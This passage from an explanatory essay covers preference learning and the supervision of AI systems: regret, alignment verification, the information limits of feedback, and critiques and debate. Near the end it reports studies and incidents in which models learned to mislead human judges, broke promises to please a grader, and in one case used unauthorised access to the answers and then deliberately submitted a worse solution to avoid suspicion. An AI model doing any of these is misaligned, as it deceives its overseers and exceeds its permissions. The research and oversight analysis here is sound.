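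Accurate gaps can greatly reduce the data needed. The guaranteed bound on DPO's error grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, for the same reason that large differences are hard to measure from mistakes. For the second method, the bound grows only polynomially, provided the noise in the ratings is moderate.

Wrong gaps need not make the result worse than DPO if the amount of trust in them is chosen well. Viano and colleagues swapped the scores of the two answers in 10% or 30% of the training pairs. As the number of swaps increased, performance fell quickly with a trust of 4 but hardly changed with a trust of 1. The formula for the best setting requires knowing how inaccurate the ratings are, so Viano and colleagues tried five values on one model and reused the best one on others of similar size.

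With accurate ratings, the first method did best in three of six tests and came second or third in the rest. But one AI model supplied the ratings and another judged the results. The earlier studies of paintings and AI outputs showed that people's ratings can be much less consistent, so developers who use human ratings may have to set the trust lower.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could indicate the strength of a preference without any extra questions. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a running total of noisy evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value. The person chooses one option if the total reaches the boundary at B first, and the other if it reaches −B first. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

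For one person and one pair of options, the model implies that

average choice / average time = difference in value / B

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Suppose B is 1. With differences of 4 and 6, mistakes occur about once in 3,000 and once in 160,000 choices, so few datasets could tell them apart. But the average times are 0.25 and 0.17, which are much easier to distinguish.

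*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to handle disagreement between people. In the example where every pair of answers seemed evenly matched, the minority with strong preferences would decide about five times as fast as everyone else. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time, chosen so that each person's weighted choices would average out to the true difference in value between the two answers for that person. Averaging over many people then gives the average difference in the population, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. The distortion falls to 1, which means nothing is lost.

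The proof requires everyone to have the same boundary, although the learner can estimate where it is. A cautious person who waits for more evidence would take longer to decide and so seem to care less. Long answers are also a problem, because reading time can hide differences in decision time.

A test of the method used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. On a scale where 1 means the estimated weights are in exactly the right proportion, the method scored 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was small because choices alone already worked well.

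*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from examples of their choices alone, but can if it is also given response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a training method in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the learned rewards.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do not assume the drift-diffusion model, and they prove that without it, average and median response times can be misleading. The right measure is a percentile that depends on how often people choose the option. If they choose it 80% of the time, the right measure is the 25th percentile of the response times for those choices. Estimating it requires many answers about the same pair, which datasets for language models rarely contain.

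The evidence from real language data is discouraging so far. *ResponseRank* tests a method that ranks each annotator's comparisons by how strong the preference seems, so that slow and fast annotators don't distort each other's results. On a dataset of text comparisons by 227 people, response times were not a useful signal, possibly because they included time spent answering other questions about each pair. Stated strength raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Agreement between four annotators worked best, raising accuracy by 3 points. But agreement measures strength only if people have similar objectives, since two groups with strong opposing views would also disagree.

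### When a rough measure is enough

Measures of size can be very inaccurate and still improve a decision. In the medical example, a developer would choose the right model even if the labellers understated the value of the fix by a factor of 200. Mistakes are more likely when the totals are close, but then the wrong choice does less harm.

When labellers give amounts, one who types 1,000 instead of 10 could outweigh thousands of correct answers, whereas a mistaken comparison counts as only one wrong vote. Developers can limit this by capping the amounts or giving each labeller a fixed total to divide among their answers. But a cap set too low would understate serious problems. If no improvement could count for more than 0.3, the two style improvements would again outweigh the medical fix.

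## Checking that the objective has been recovered

When a learner stops asking questions, we need to check whether its estimate is good enough. Two checks use only the answers already given: the distance between the remaining candidates and the most the current choice could lose. Two others require extra questions, one to look for contradictions and the other to test the learner's predictions.

### The greatest distance between candidates

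If the candidate set contains the true weights, any estimate chosen from it is off by at most the distance between the two candidates furthest apart. The table shows this distance for the manager's first four answers, with each cut through the centroid.

| Answers so far | Range of t1 (brevity) | Range of t2 (tone) | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1.41 |
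| 2 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.22 to 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.67 | 0.47 |

The first answer halved the area of the set but left this distance unchanged. After four answers, if two reports differ by 3 units of brevity and 4 of tone, the estimated difference in value is wrong by at most 5 × 0.47, or about 2.3 units of accuracy.

With many weights, the two most distant candidates are hard to find. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead draw a box around all the candidates and use its diagonal, which can't be shorter than the distance between those two. They asked 26 people to compare possible results of the US heart transplant system, described by six measures such as survival on the waiting list and distance travelled by donor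 hearts. Learning each person's weights to within 0.05, with the weights scaled to a total length of 1, took 40 comparisons on average and 74 at most. This guarantee of accuracy assumes that the person's answers fit some set of weights.

### Worst-case regret

Many decisions don't require such precise weights. Regret is the value lost by choosing one outcome when another would have been better. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, measure a choice by its worst case:

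worst-case regret of x = largest value of (value of best option − value of x) under any remaining candidate

The minimax regret choice is the option for which this number is smallest.

Suppose the manager has given two answers, so the candidate set is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.67, 0) and (0.67, 0.67). The assistant must choose among drafts A, B, C and D, where D is the later draft with accuracy 6, brevity 0 and tone 2. Because the values are weighted sums, the largest regret is always at a corner.

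| Draft | Value | Regret at (0, 0) | Regret at (0.67, 0) | Regret at (0.67, 0.67) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 4 t1 + 2 t2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5 + 2 t1 + 3 t2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| C | 4 + 4 t1 + 3 t2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| D | 6 + 2 t2 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Draft A is the minimax regret choice, but it could still be worse than D by 1 unit of accuracy. The second answer ruled out more than half of the remaining weights but left this figure at 1.

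Suppose the assistant had used its second question to compare A with D instead. The manager prefers A, so t1 is greater than 0.25. Draft A is then the best of the four under every remaining candidate, so its worst-case regret is zero and the choice is settled. But the weights are less certain than they were after the original second question. The weight for brevity could be anything from 0.25 to 1, and the most distant candidates are 1.25 apart instead of 0.94. Boutilier and colleagues likewise report that asking about the parts of the objective relevant to the current decision worked much better in practice than halving the largest remaining gap.

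Unlike a regret of 1, a regret of zero doesn't depend on how we measure the size of differences in value, because A would still be best after any increasing transformation of the values. Boutilier and colleagues point out that we can't say how good a choice that might not be the best is without knowing something about how strong the person's preferences are. In the example, trades against accuracy provide the unit. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, get a unit from gambles between the best and worst outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

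Worst-case regret can be too pessimistic. If every point in the triangle were equally likely, D would be better than A only 14% of the time, and A's average regret would be about 0.05. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a good average does little to help someone whose own result is far from the best, and that the probabilities of different objectives are often hard to estimate.

The same calculation works for a robot's policies. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. No other policy can beat it by more than that regret under any reward function that fits the answers.

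A low regret applies only to the options it was calculated for, so next week's drafts need a new calculation. Zilberstein and colleagues show that regret limits the error in the weights if the options include every mix of features, each scaled to length 1. The worst-case regret is then half the square of the largest possible error, so an error of 0.05 corresponds to a regret of 0.00125.

### Contradictions and missing features

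The first two checks assume that the true objective is in the candidate set. If the set becomes empty, either some of the answers or the model of the objective must be wrong. But a learner that always cuts through the middle of the set can never empty it, because some candidates remain whichever answer the person gives. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would still appear to have precise weights. To detect contradictions, the learner has to ask some questions whose answers it can already predict.

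After the four answers in the first table, t1 must be between 0.52 and 0.67, so the manager should prefer a unit of brevity to 0.5 units of accuracy. If they choose accuracy, no candidate fits all five answers. We can then calculate the smallest error we must allow in each answer for some candidate to fit. Here that error is only 0.01 units of accuracy, so the manager may have misjudged a near-tie. If they had preferred just 0.1 units of accuracy to the unit of brevity, the error would be 0.21 units, and it would be worth repeating the conflicting questions.

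A set that keeps shrinking towards one edge is another warning, because the true weights may lie beyond that edge. If the edge is the limit of the starting range, the range may be too narrow, which Xie and colleagues' method can detect. If an earlier answer created the edge, that answer may be wrong.

If the manager repeats the same conflicting answers, the model may lack a feature, such as layout in the earlier example. If the manager consistently prefers one of two reports with identical scores for accuracy, brevity and tone, something the model leaves out matters to them. We can test the linear form by offering the same trade at different starting points. If the manager would give up 0.6 units of accuracy to shorten a long report by one unit, but only 0.2 to shorten a brief one by the same amount, no single weight for brevity fits both answers.

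Xie and colleagues suggest starting with a few features and adding more until the person is satisfied with the result. This method can miss a feature that hasn't yet affected anything the person has seen.

Finding weights that fit every answer doesn't prove that the features are right, partly because a model with many weights can fit almost anything. Ten fixed two-choice questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers. With two unknown weights, at most 56 of those patterns can be fitted by any choice of weights, so random answers would usually produce a contradiction. With ten unknown weights, all 1,024 can fit, so the lack of a contradiction is no evidence that the features are right.

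A wrong feature can also stand in for the right one without producing contradictions, as brevity did for layout. The model of how people choose may be wrong too, and Skalse and Abate doubt that any such model can be completely accurate.

### Predicting new answers

The most direct test of a learned objective is to predict answers that the learner hasn't used. After learning each person's weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked that person to make ten more comparisons, chosen at random. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% excluding those where the person said the options were too close to call.

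The figure rose to 91.2% when the team also counted wrong predictions as correct if they missed by no more than 0.1. Any model would score better under that rule. The learned weights also determine the size of each miss, so an error in them could make a serious mistake look small.

Ten questions per person give only a rough result. If the weights really predict 76% of someone's answers, the score on ten questions will typically vary by about 14 percentage points by chance alone.

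The manager's mistakes also limit the score. If the manager answers correctly 80% of the time, even the true weights will predict only 80% of the answers. We can estimate this limit by repeating some questions. If the manager gave the same answer only 68% of the time, which implies 80% accuracy when errors are independent, a model that scores 76% would have little room for improvement. If the manager almost never changed an answer, a model with the same score would probably be missing something.

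Zilberstein and colleagues also checked whether a more flexible model could predict better. They gave language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best language model method predicted 79.2% of the new answers, compared with 82.3% for the linear weights. This is some evidence for the linear form, but the gap is only four answers out of 130, and the language models may have used the explanations poorly.

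### What accuracy on comparisons misses

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much value it loses. Suppose one model gets 5% of comparisons wrong and loses 10 units of value on each mistake, while another gets 10% wrong and loses 0.1 on each. The first model is more accurate, but it loses an average of 0.5 units per comparison, while the second loses 0.01. A model can also get every ordinary comparison right and still have the wrong objective for choosing between gambles.

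A test also checks the learned objective only on outcomes like those it includes. If layout and brevity go together in the test reports too, a model that confuses the two will still score perfectly. Searching for the best outcome makes this problem worse, because it can lead far outside the range that people have judged. Suppose the manager compares reports of 5 to 10 pages and always prefers the shorter one. An assistant that learns "shorter is better" will predict every new comparison in that range correctly, but it will submit a blank page when it searches for the best report. The test should therefore include the outcomes that the learned objective ranks highest.

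Zilberstein and colleagues used the average of their participants' weights to design a policy for allocating hearts. In simulations, it achieved 95% of the best possible value, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But both percentages measure value by the learned objective, so they show how well each policy serves that objective, not whether it is right. Asking the participants to compare the results of the two policies would be a better test of the objective.

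### Value alignment verification

Once we know the manager's weights, we may want to check whether another agent would act in line with them. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, design a short test for this, which they compare to a driving test. An agent is aligned if everything it might do under its own objective is also best under the person's, so its weights don't have to match theirs. The test takes four steps to construct:

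1. Work out the best behaviour under the person's objective.
2. For each situation, write an inequality requiring each best action to be worth more than each worse one.
3. Use linear programming to remove every inequality that the others already imply.
4. Turn the remaining inequalities into questions.

Under the manager's true weights, A is the best of the four drafts. Another assistant gives accuracy a weight of 1 and the other features weights between 0 and 1. It will also choose A if

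2 t1 − t2 > 0 (A is better than B)

1 − t2 > 0 (A is better than C)

4 t1 − 1 > 0 (A is better than D)

The comparison with C is unnecessary if t2 is below 1, so two questions are enough. For a single decision, we could just ask the assistant which draft it would choose. The test is useful when a few inequalities cover many decisions.

In one of Brown and colleagues' simulations, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal without entering water. Two questions are enough to verify its behaviour on every square: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep wandering, and whether it would rather cross extra land than enter water. Both preferences have to be strict, because a robot that valued everything equally would pass a test that allowed ties and might still walk into the water.

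Brown and colleagues prove that a test of this kind can certify an agent if the tester can ask for its weights, its rewards, its estimates of long-term value or its preferences between runs. Watching a finite number of actions can't provide certainty, because even an agent that picks one of four actions at random has about a one in a million chance of choosing the only right one ten times in a row.

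Two specially built environments are also provably enough to check an agent's values for every state, to within a chosen tolerance. In each state, the agent can stay or gamble between the best and worst states. If the person values a state at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, an aligned agent should stay when the chance of the best state is 55% and gamble when it is 65%. The result then holds for any environment with the same states and rewards. However, the tester must see the agent's whole policy, which for 1,000 states means about 2,000 choices.

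When a person can't write down their objective, any test of whether it has been recovered has to use their comparisons. In a driving simulation with a simulated person, the best tests correctly classified every agent as aligned or misaligned, and one needed only six questions chosen from 100 comparisons. But an agent counted as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much longer list of similar questions. The result therefore shows that a short test can replace a long one, but it doesn't show that the agents would drive well.

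A pilot study with real preferences, supplied by the researchers, reached 72% accuracy on a set of agents chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers decided which agents were aligned by checking whether one planned drive looked reasonable, and they acknowledge that this check could miss bad behaviour in unusual situations.

The guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that the agent's objective and the person's are weighted sums of the same features, and that the agent acts to maximise its own objective. If the agent's objective also depends on something that doesn't vary in the questions, the agent can pass the test and still behave badly. Brown and colleagues suggest that robots could detect when their features don't explain a person's input and ask about the missing features.

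The theorem also assumes that the agent answers honestly. An agent that knows which answers the tester wants could give them and then act on a different objective. The two-environment test relies on behaviour instead of stated preferences, but it still assumes that the agent behaves during the test as it would elsewhere.

### Failure signs

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Some candidates are still far apart | Ask about the weight with the widest range, if future decisions will depend on it |
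| The current choice has a high worst-case regret | Compare it with the rival that could beat it by the most |
| No candidate fits all the answers | Repeat the conflicting questions, then look for missing features if the answers don't change |
| The candidate set shrinks towards an edge | Widen the starting range, or recheck the answer that created the edge |
| The person consistently prefers one of two outcomes with identical scores | Find out what differs and add it as a feature |
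| The model predicts new answers less well than the person's own consistency allows | Revise the features, the linear form or the model of mistakes |
| The model predicts well, but the person dislikes the outcome it chooses | Collect comparisons between outcomes like that one |
| Another agent passes the test but acts differently afterwards | Stop relying on its answers, and test its behaviour in more varied situations |

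## Supervising AI systems whose work people cannot grade precisely

Most of the guarantees so far depend on five conditions: the learner knows the features, only a few features matter, the learner can choose its questions, the answers are honest, and the objective doesn't change. A drone with seven weights and an attentive teacher comes close to meeting all five, but a language model that writes software or research reports does not.

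| Condition | How far it holds for language models |
|---|---|
| Known features | Pretraining supplies features, but nobody has named them and they change during further training |
| Few dimensions | There are thousands of features, though perhaps only a few matter to the person |
| Chosen questions | Developers can choose which answers people compare, but only from those the model produces |
| Honest answers | People usually answer sincerely, but they can judge only what they notice |
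| Fixed objective | People disagree with each other, and their standards change as models improve |

Sincere feedback can still reward flawed work. A reviewer who overlooks a security flaw in a program may prefer that program to a safer one. Training then rewards the model for writing similar programs, so the flaws that reviewers overlook can become more common. The theorems that allow for random mistakes don't cover this case.

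Developers successfully train language models with comparisons, even though the models' billions of parameters make the number of dimensions look like a worse problem.

### How a few comparisons can steer a large model

N comparisons carry at most N bits of information about an objective. Setting seven billion parameters would take at least seven billion comparisons, even if each parameter needed only one bit.

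Comparisons don't have to set every parameter because a model learns most of what it needs in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. By the end, the model can represent properties such as tone and accuracy, and comparisons only have to show how much each one counts.

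If all 4,096 of LLaMA 7B's features matter, for example, finding every weight to within 1% of its range takes at least 27,200 answers. If only ten matter, but we don't know which, the minimum falls to 165, with about 98 to identify the ten features and 67 to find their weights. These minimums assume error-free answers to perfectly chosen questions. A real preference for accuracy may also depend on hundreds of the network's features.

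Zhao, Dai and Awasthi give evidence that later training mostly reinforces abilities from pretraining. Worked examples can improve a model's reasoning even when the reasoning in them is wrong. Training on a single problem can work well, and pretrained models already show many of the reasoning behaviours that later training makes more common. If a model already has 100 strategies and sorts prompts into 1,000 types, choosing a strategy for every type takes at least 6,644 bits. A comparison gives at most one bit, so this requires at least 6,644 comparisons, which is a realistic number.

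This also limits what a model can learn from comparisons. They can train it to favour its most careful medical answers, but if none of its answers mentions a recent discovery, raters cannot prefer one that does.

Extra comparisons improve reward models slowly. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. At 1.1 points per doubling, gaining five more points would take about 23 times as many comparisons. We would expect the larger gain from network size if pretraining supplies the features.

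*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgements. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance, whatever their size. With more data they all improved, the larger ones generally faster. That threshold is far above the minimum of 165 but far below the number of parameters.

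### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward provides information even more slowly. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called an episode, and then receives a pass or a fail. That result carries at most one bit, although the attempt may contain thousands of tokens. In supervised learning, where the model imitates an example, every token of the example can teach it something. Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning therefore absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token.

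They tested this idea with LoRA, a method that leaves a network's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B attempted about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which provides at most 320,000 bits of feedback. Training the smallest version of LoRA, which has about three million adjustable numbers, less than 0.04% of the full network's size, worked as well as training the whole network. In supervised learning on large datasets, small versions of LoRA fell behind, apparently because they ran out of capacity. These results fit the argument but don't prove it, because three million numbers can store far more than 320,000 bits.

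The check provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. At a 10% success rate it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it provides 0.08. Thinking Machines' method also subtracts the average reward for each problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 32 attempts and a 1% success rate, this happens about 72% of the time.

Longer tasks yield less information per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that one attempt can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still earn a single reward. We can also measure the information against the time a skilled person would need for the task. The last column below uses 67 bits, the minimum needed to locate ten weights to within 1% of their range.

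| Length of task for a skilled person | Most bits per hour of work | Hours of work needed for 67 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 1.1 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 67 |
| 8 hours | 0.125 | 536 |
| 40 hours | 0.025 | 2,680 |

The tasks that models can complete are getting longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. If that rate continued, and developers gave one verdict on each of the longest tasks their models could complete, the bits of feedback per hour of work would fall to an eighth every year. A comparison needs two finished pieces of work, which halves the bits per hour.

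AI systems can do this work much faster than people, so the hours matter less when a computer checks the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million episodes. At the 1.9 minutes lawyers took per comparison in *JudgmentBench*, people would have needed about 168,000 hours to supply one comparison for each episode. This helps to explain why, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds, recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

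Developers can get more information from a long task by asking for feedback more often. A single seven-level rating carries up to 2.8 bits, while hourly yes-or-no verdicts on a 40-hour project carry up to 40. But the hourly verdicts help only if the judge can recognise good unfinished work, and an experiment that fails in the second hour may make the final result possible. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi note that many methods for rewarding individual steps still depend on an automatic check of the final answer, which research reports don't have.

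### Judging research

People's judgements of open-ended work can be barely more consistent than chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to judge AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored the proposals in each group from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The team estimated agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with the other's, so researchers who had persuaded each other could not inflate the estimate.

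| Preferences included | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Those held with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Same, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

If both options are equally likely to win, 53% agreement means that one researcher's preference gives about 0.003 bits of information about another's. At 68% agreement, it gives nearly 0.1 bits, more than 35 times as much. It may therefore be better to collect fewer, more careful judgements than many quick ones. Some of the disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal, and discussion can easily fix misreadings.

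The last two rows also leave out the hardest cases, so the 77% agreement on the final benchmark's 92 pairs doesn't measure how well researchers can choose between two similar proposals. A stricter measure, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

AI judges did worse than the researchers. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the benchmark 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

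*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test and may give clearer results. It reconstructs 1,099 machine learning proposals from conference submissions and labels them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trains a judge of research ideas on preferences derived from the scientific community's responses to earlier work. These responses provide far more data than a panel of experts could, but the judge may learn what attracts attention as well as what is good.

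The result can also depend on which part of research we ask about. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. A single overall rating would hide this difference. They also mention a broader analysis in which AI's ability to direct its own research already exceeds an expert baseline.

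### How METR handles tasks that are hard to score

METR uses people's judgements where it has no automatic check. Newsroom America describes a task in which models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, but METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

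These labels work like approvals that also show roughly how close the work is to the standard. Like other approvals, they can show that every design is poor, but METR's standard may shift as its researchers get used to better work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Another approach is to collect human judgements first and test whether a model can match them. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. This lets a computer score a model's answers to questions that have no agreed answer, but the score measures agreement with the raters. Newsroom America reports that models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

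METR also sets open-ended projects, such as Sunlight, which asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to conduct its own research and write a report (METR, 2026). On an earlier research task, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, even though it solved software problems that no public model had solved in METR's tests before. A pass-or-fail score on the software would not have shown this weakness.

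METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model but limited that claim to verifiable tasks, which its evidence covers. The higher marks for evaluation design suggest that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but without a common scale we cannot tell whether they are improving as quickly.

### Learning what the judge approves

Feedback shows what the judge prefers after seeing the work, which may not be what they would prefer if they fully understood the work. Suppose the report-writing assistant can shorten a report by one unit by dropping evidence worth 0.9 units of accuracy. The manager's true weight for brevity is 0.6, so the change makes the report worse by 0.3. But the manager notices only a third of the lost accuracy, so the shorter report seems better by 0.3, and they choose it.

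A finer scale doesn't help, because even a perfectly consistent manager who gave exact ratings would rate the shorter report 0.3 higher, which is a precise measurement of the wrong thing. Repeating the question doesn't help either, because the error is persistent.

Training can make such errors more common by rewarding the model whenever they occur. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right. After training, the models convinced people more often without being right more often. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

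Although nobody had told them to mislead anyone, the trained models sometimes invented evidence or cited only the evidence that supported their answer. Some of their programs passed the simple tests that people ran but failed more thorough ones, and were also harder to read. The time limit probably made people easier to fool, but it is realistic when developers need many thousands of judgements.

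A model might learn a style that judges like. It might also learn to work out what the judge will reward and aim for that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking creates an identifiability problem. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intended, so more training data of that kind can't distinguish them.

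To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their grader, an automatic process that scores their work. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers want the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much the copies' behaviour differed.

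They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that came from two stages of reinforcement learning and had received no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
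|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version followed the grader much more closely, even though the documents in both columns gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The same trend appeared across 14 coding tests, where the conflicts were over harmless matters such as which type of quotation mark to use. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leadership and left the grader out, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

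To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, and the method correctly identified that authority. They acknowledge that the invented documents could still favour one authority in some way they didn't notice. The tests cover only coding and a few related tasks, so a model might behave differently in ordinary conversation. Because these versions of o3 had no safety training, the figures don't measure how often a released model would break a promise.

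Other models have also tried to satisfy the grader rather than do the task. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. A judge who saw only the score would have had no reason to investigate.

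### Giving judges more information

If judges make mistakes because they lack information, we can give them more of it and keep the questions simple. Suppose a second AI system lists the evidence that the assistant removed from the report. The manager can then compare the full loss of 0.9 units of accuracy with the gain of 0.6 from brevity, and correctly choose the longer version, while still giving only one bit of feedback.

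Critiques of this kind help people find mistakes. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. For errors that had arisen naturally in AI-written code, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time.

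The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it invented fewer problems than it did alone and found about as many real ones. But a critic can't help with flaws it doesn't mention, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that models may detect flaws they don't describe. A critic trained on people's approval may also learn to write convincing rather than correct criticism.

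Debate is meant to address this by giving two systems opposite sides to argue, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested it with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

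| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| A weaker AI model | 48% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite with a single model. One likely reason is that persuasion helps judges find the truth only when someone argues for it and the judges can check the evidence.

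Debate has helped less in other experiments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people arguments for two possible answers, followed by counter-arguments. The judges, who also had limited time to read part of the passage, did no better with the arguments than without them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. When both had the same information, as in mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed. The judges did consistently better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

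Debate therefore seems more useful when the judge lacks evidence than when they can't follow the reasoning. Supervisors of advanced AI will often be unable to follow it. *Automated alignment researchers*, from Anthropic, describes a future in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. A genuine quotation from that code would prove little to a judge who couldn't tell what the code did.

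Another option is to break the work into parts that people or computers can check. A reviewer who can't judge a whole program can still run tests on each component, and a manager can check a report's ten most important figures against their sources. If a report has 100 figures and five are wrong, a random sample of ten will include a wrong one only about 42% of the time, so finding no errors in the sample is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Ten checks can reveal much more if a critic directs the reviewer to the most doubtful figures, though a critic working with the author could direct the reviewer to correct ones instead.

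Discussion between people has a similar benefit and doesn't depend on another AI system. In the *TASTE* study, it gave researchers a chance to notice what they had misread. But it takes more time, so developers might save it for judgements that affect important decisions and use quick comparisons for the rest.

### Choosing feedback for each situation

| Situation | Feedback to use | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
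|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof | Pass or fail, with separate checks on parts of a long task | Whether the work meets the tested requirements | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| People can easily judge two short answers | Comparisons, with an "about equal" option | Which answer is better for that prompt | How much the difference matters compared with other prompts |
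| Improving some answers makes others worse | Stated strengths of preference, or comparisons across prompts | Which improvements deserve priority | Exact sizes, and how to weigh different people's objectives |
| Experts disagree about a long report or research proposal | Independent scores, then discussion and revised scores with stated confidence | Clear differences in quality | Close decisions, and errors that all the experts share |
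| A project takes days and has no automatic check | Approval against a fixed standard at several stages | Whether the work is good enough to continue | Which early decisions will prove valuable |
| An agent is acting while somebody watches | A stop signal with a stated reason | That the agent should not continue as planned | What it should have done instead |
| The judge lacks evidence that the system has | Critiques or debate with evidence the judge can verify, then a comparison | Disputes that the evidence can resolve | Flaws that no critic mentions |
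| The judge can't follow the reasoning even with help | Checks on separate parts, with the most doubtful ones first | Whether those parts are correct | Whether the parts work together as intended |
| The system may be trying to please its judge | Tests that change what the system believes the judge rewards | Whether its behaviour depends on those beliefs | How it will behave when it believes nobody is judging |
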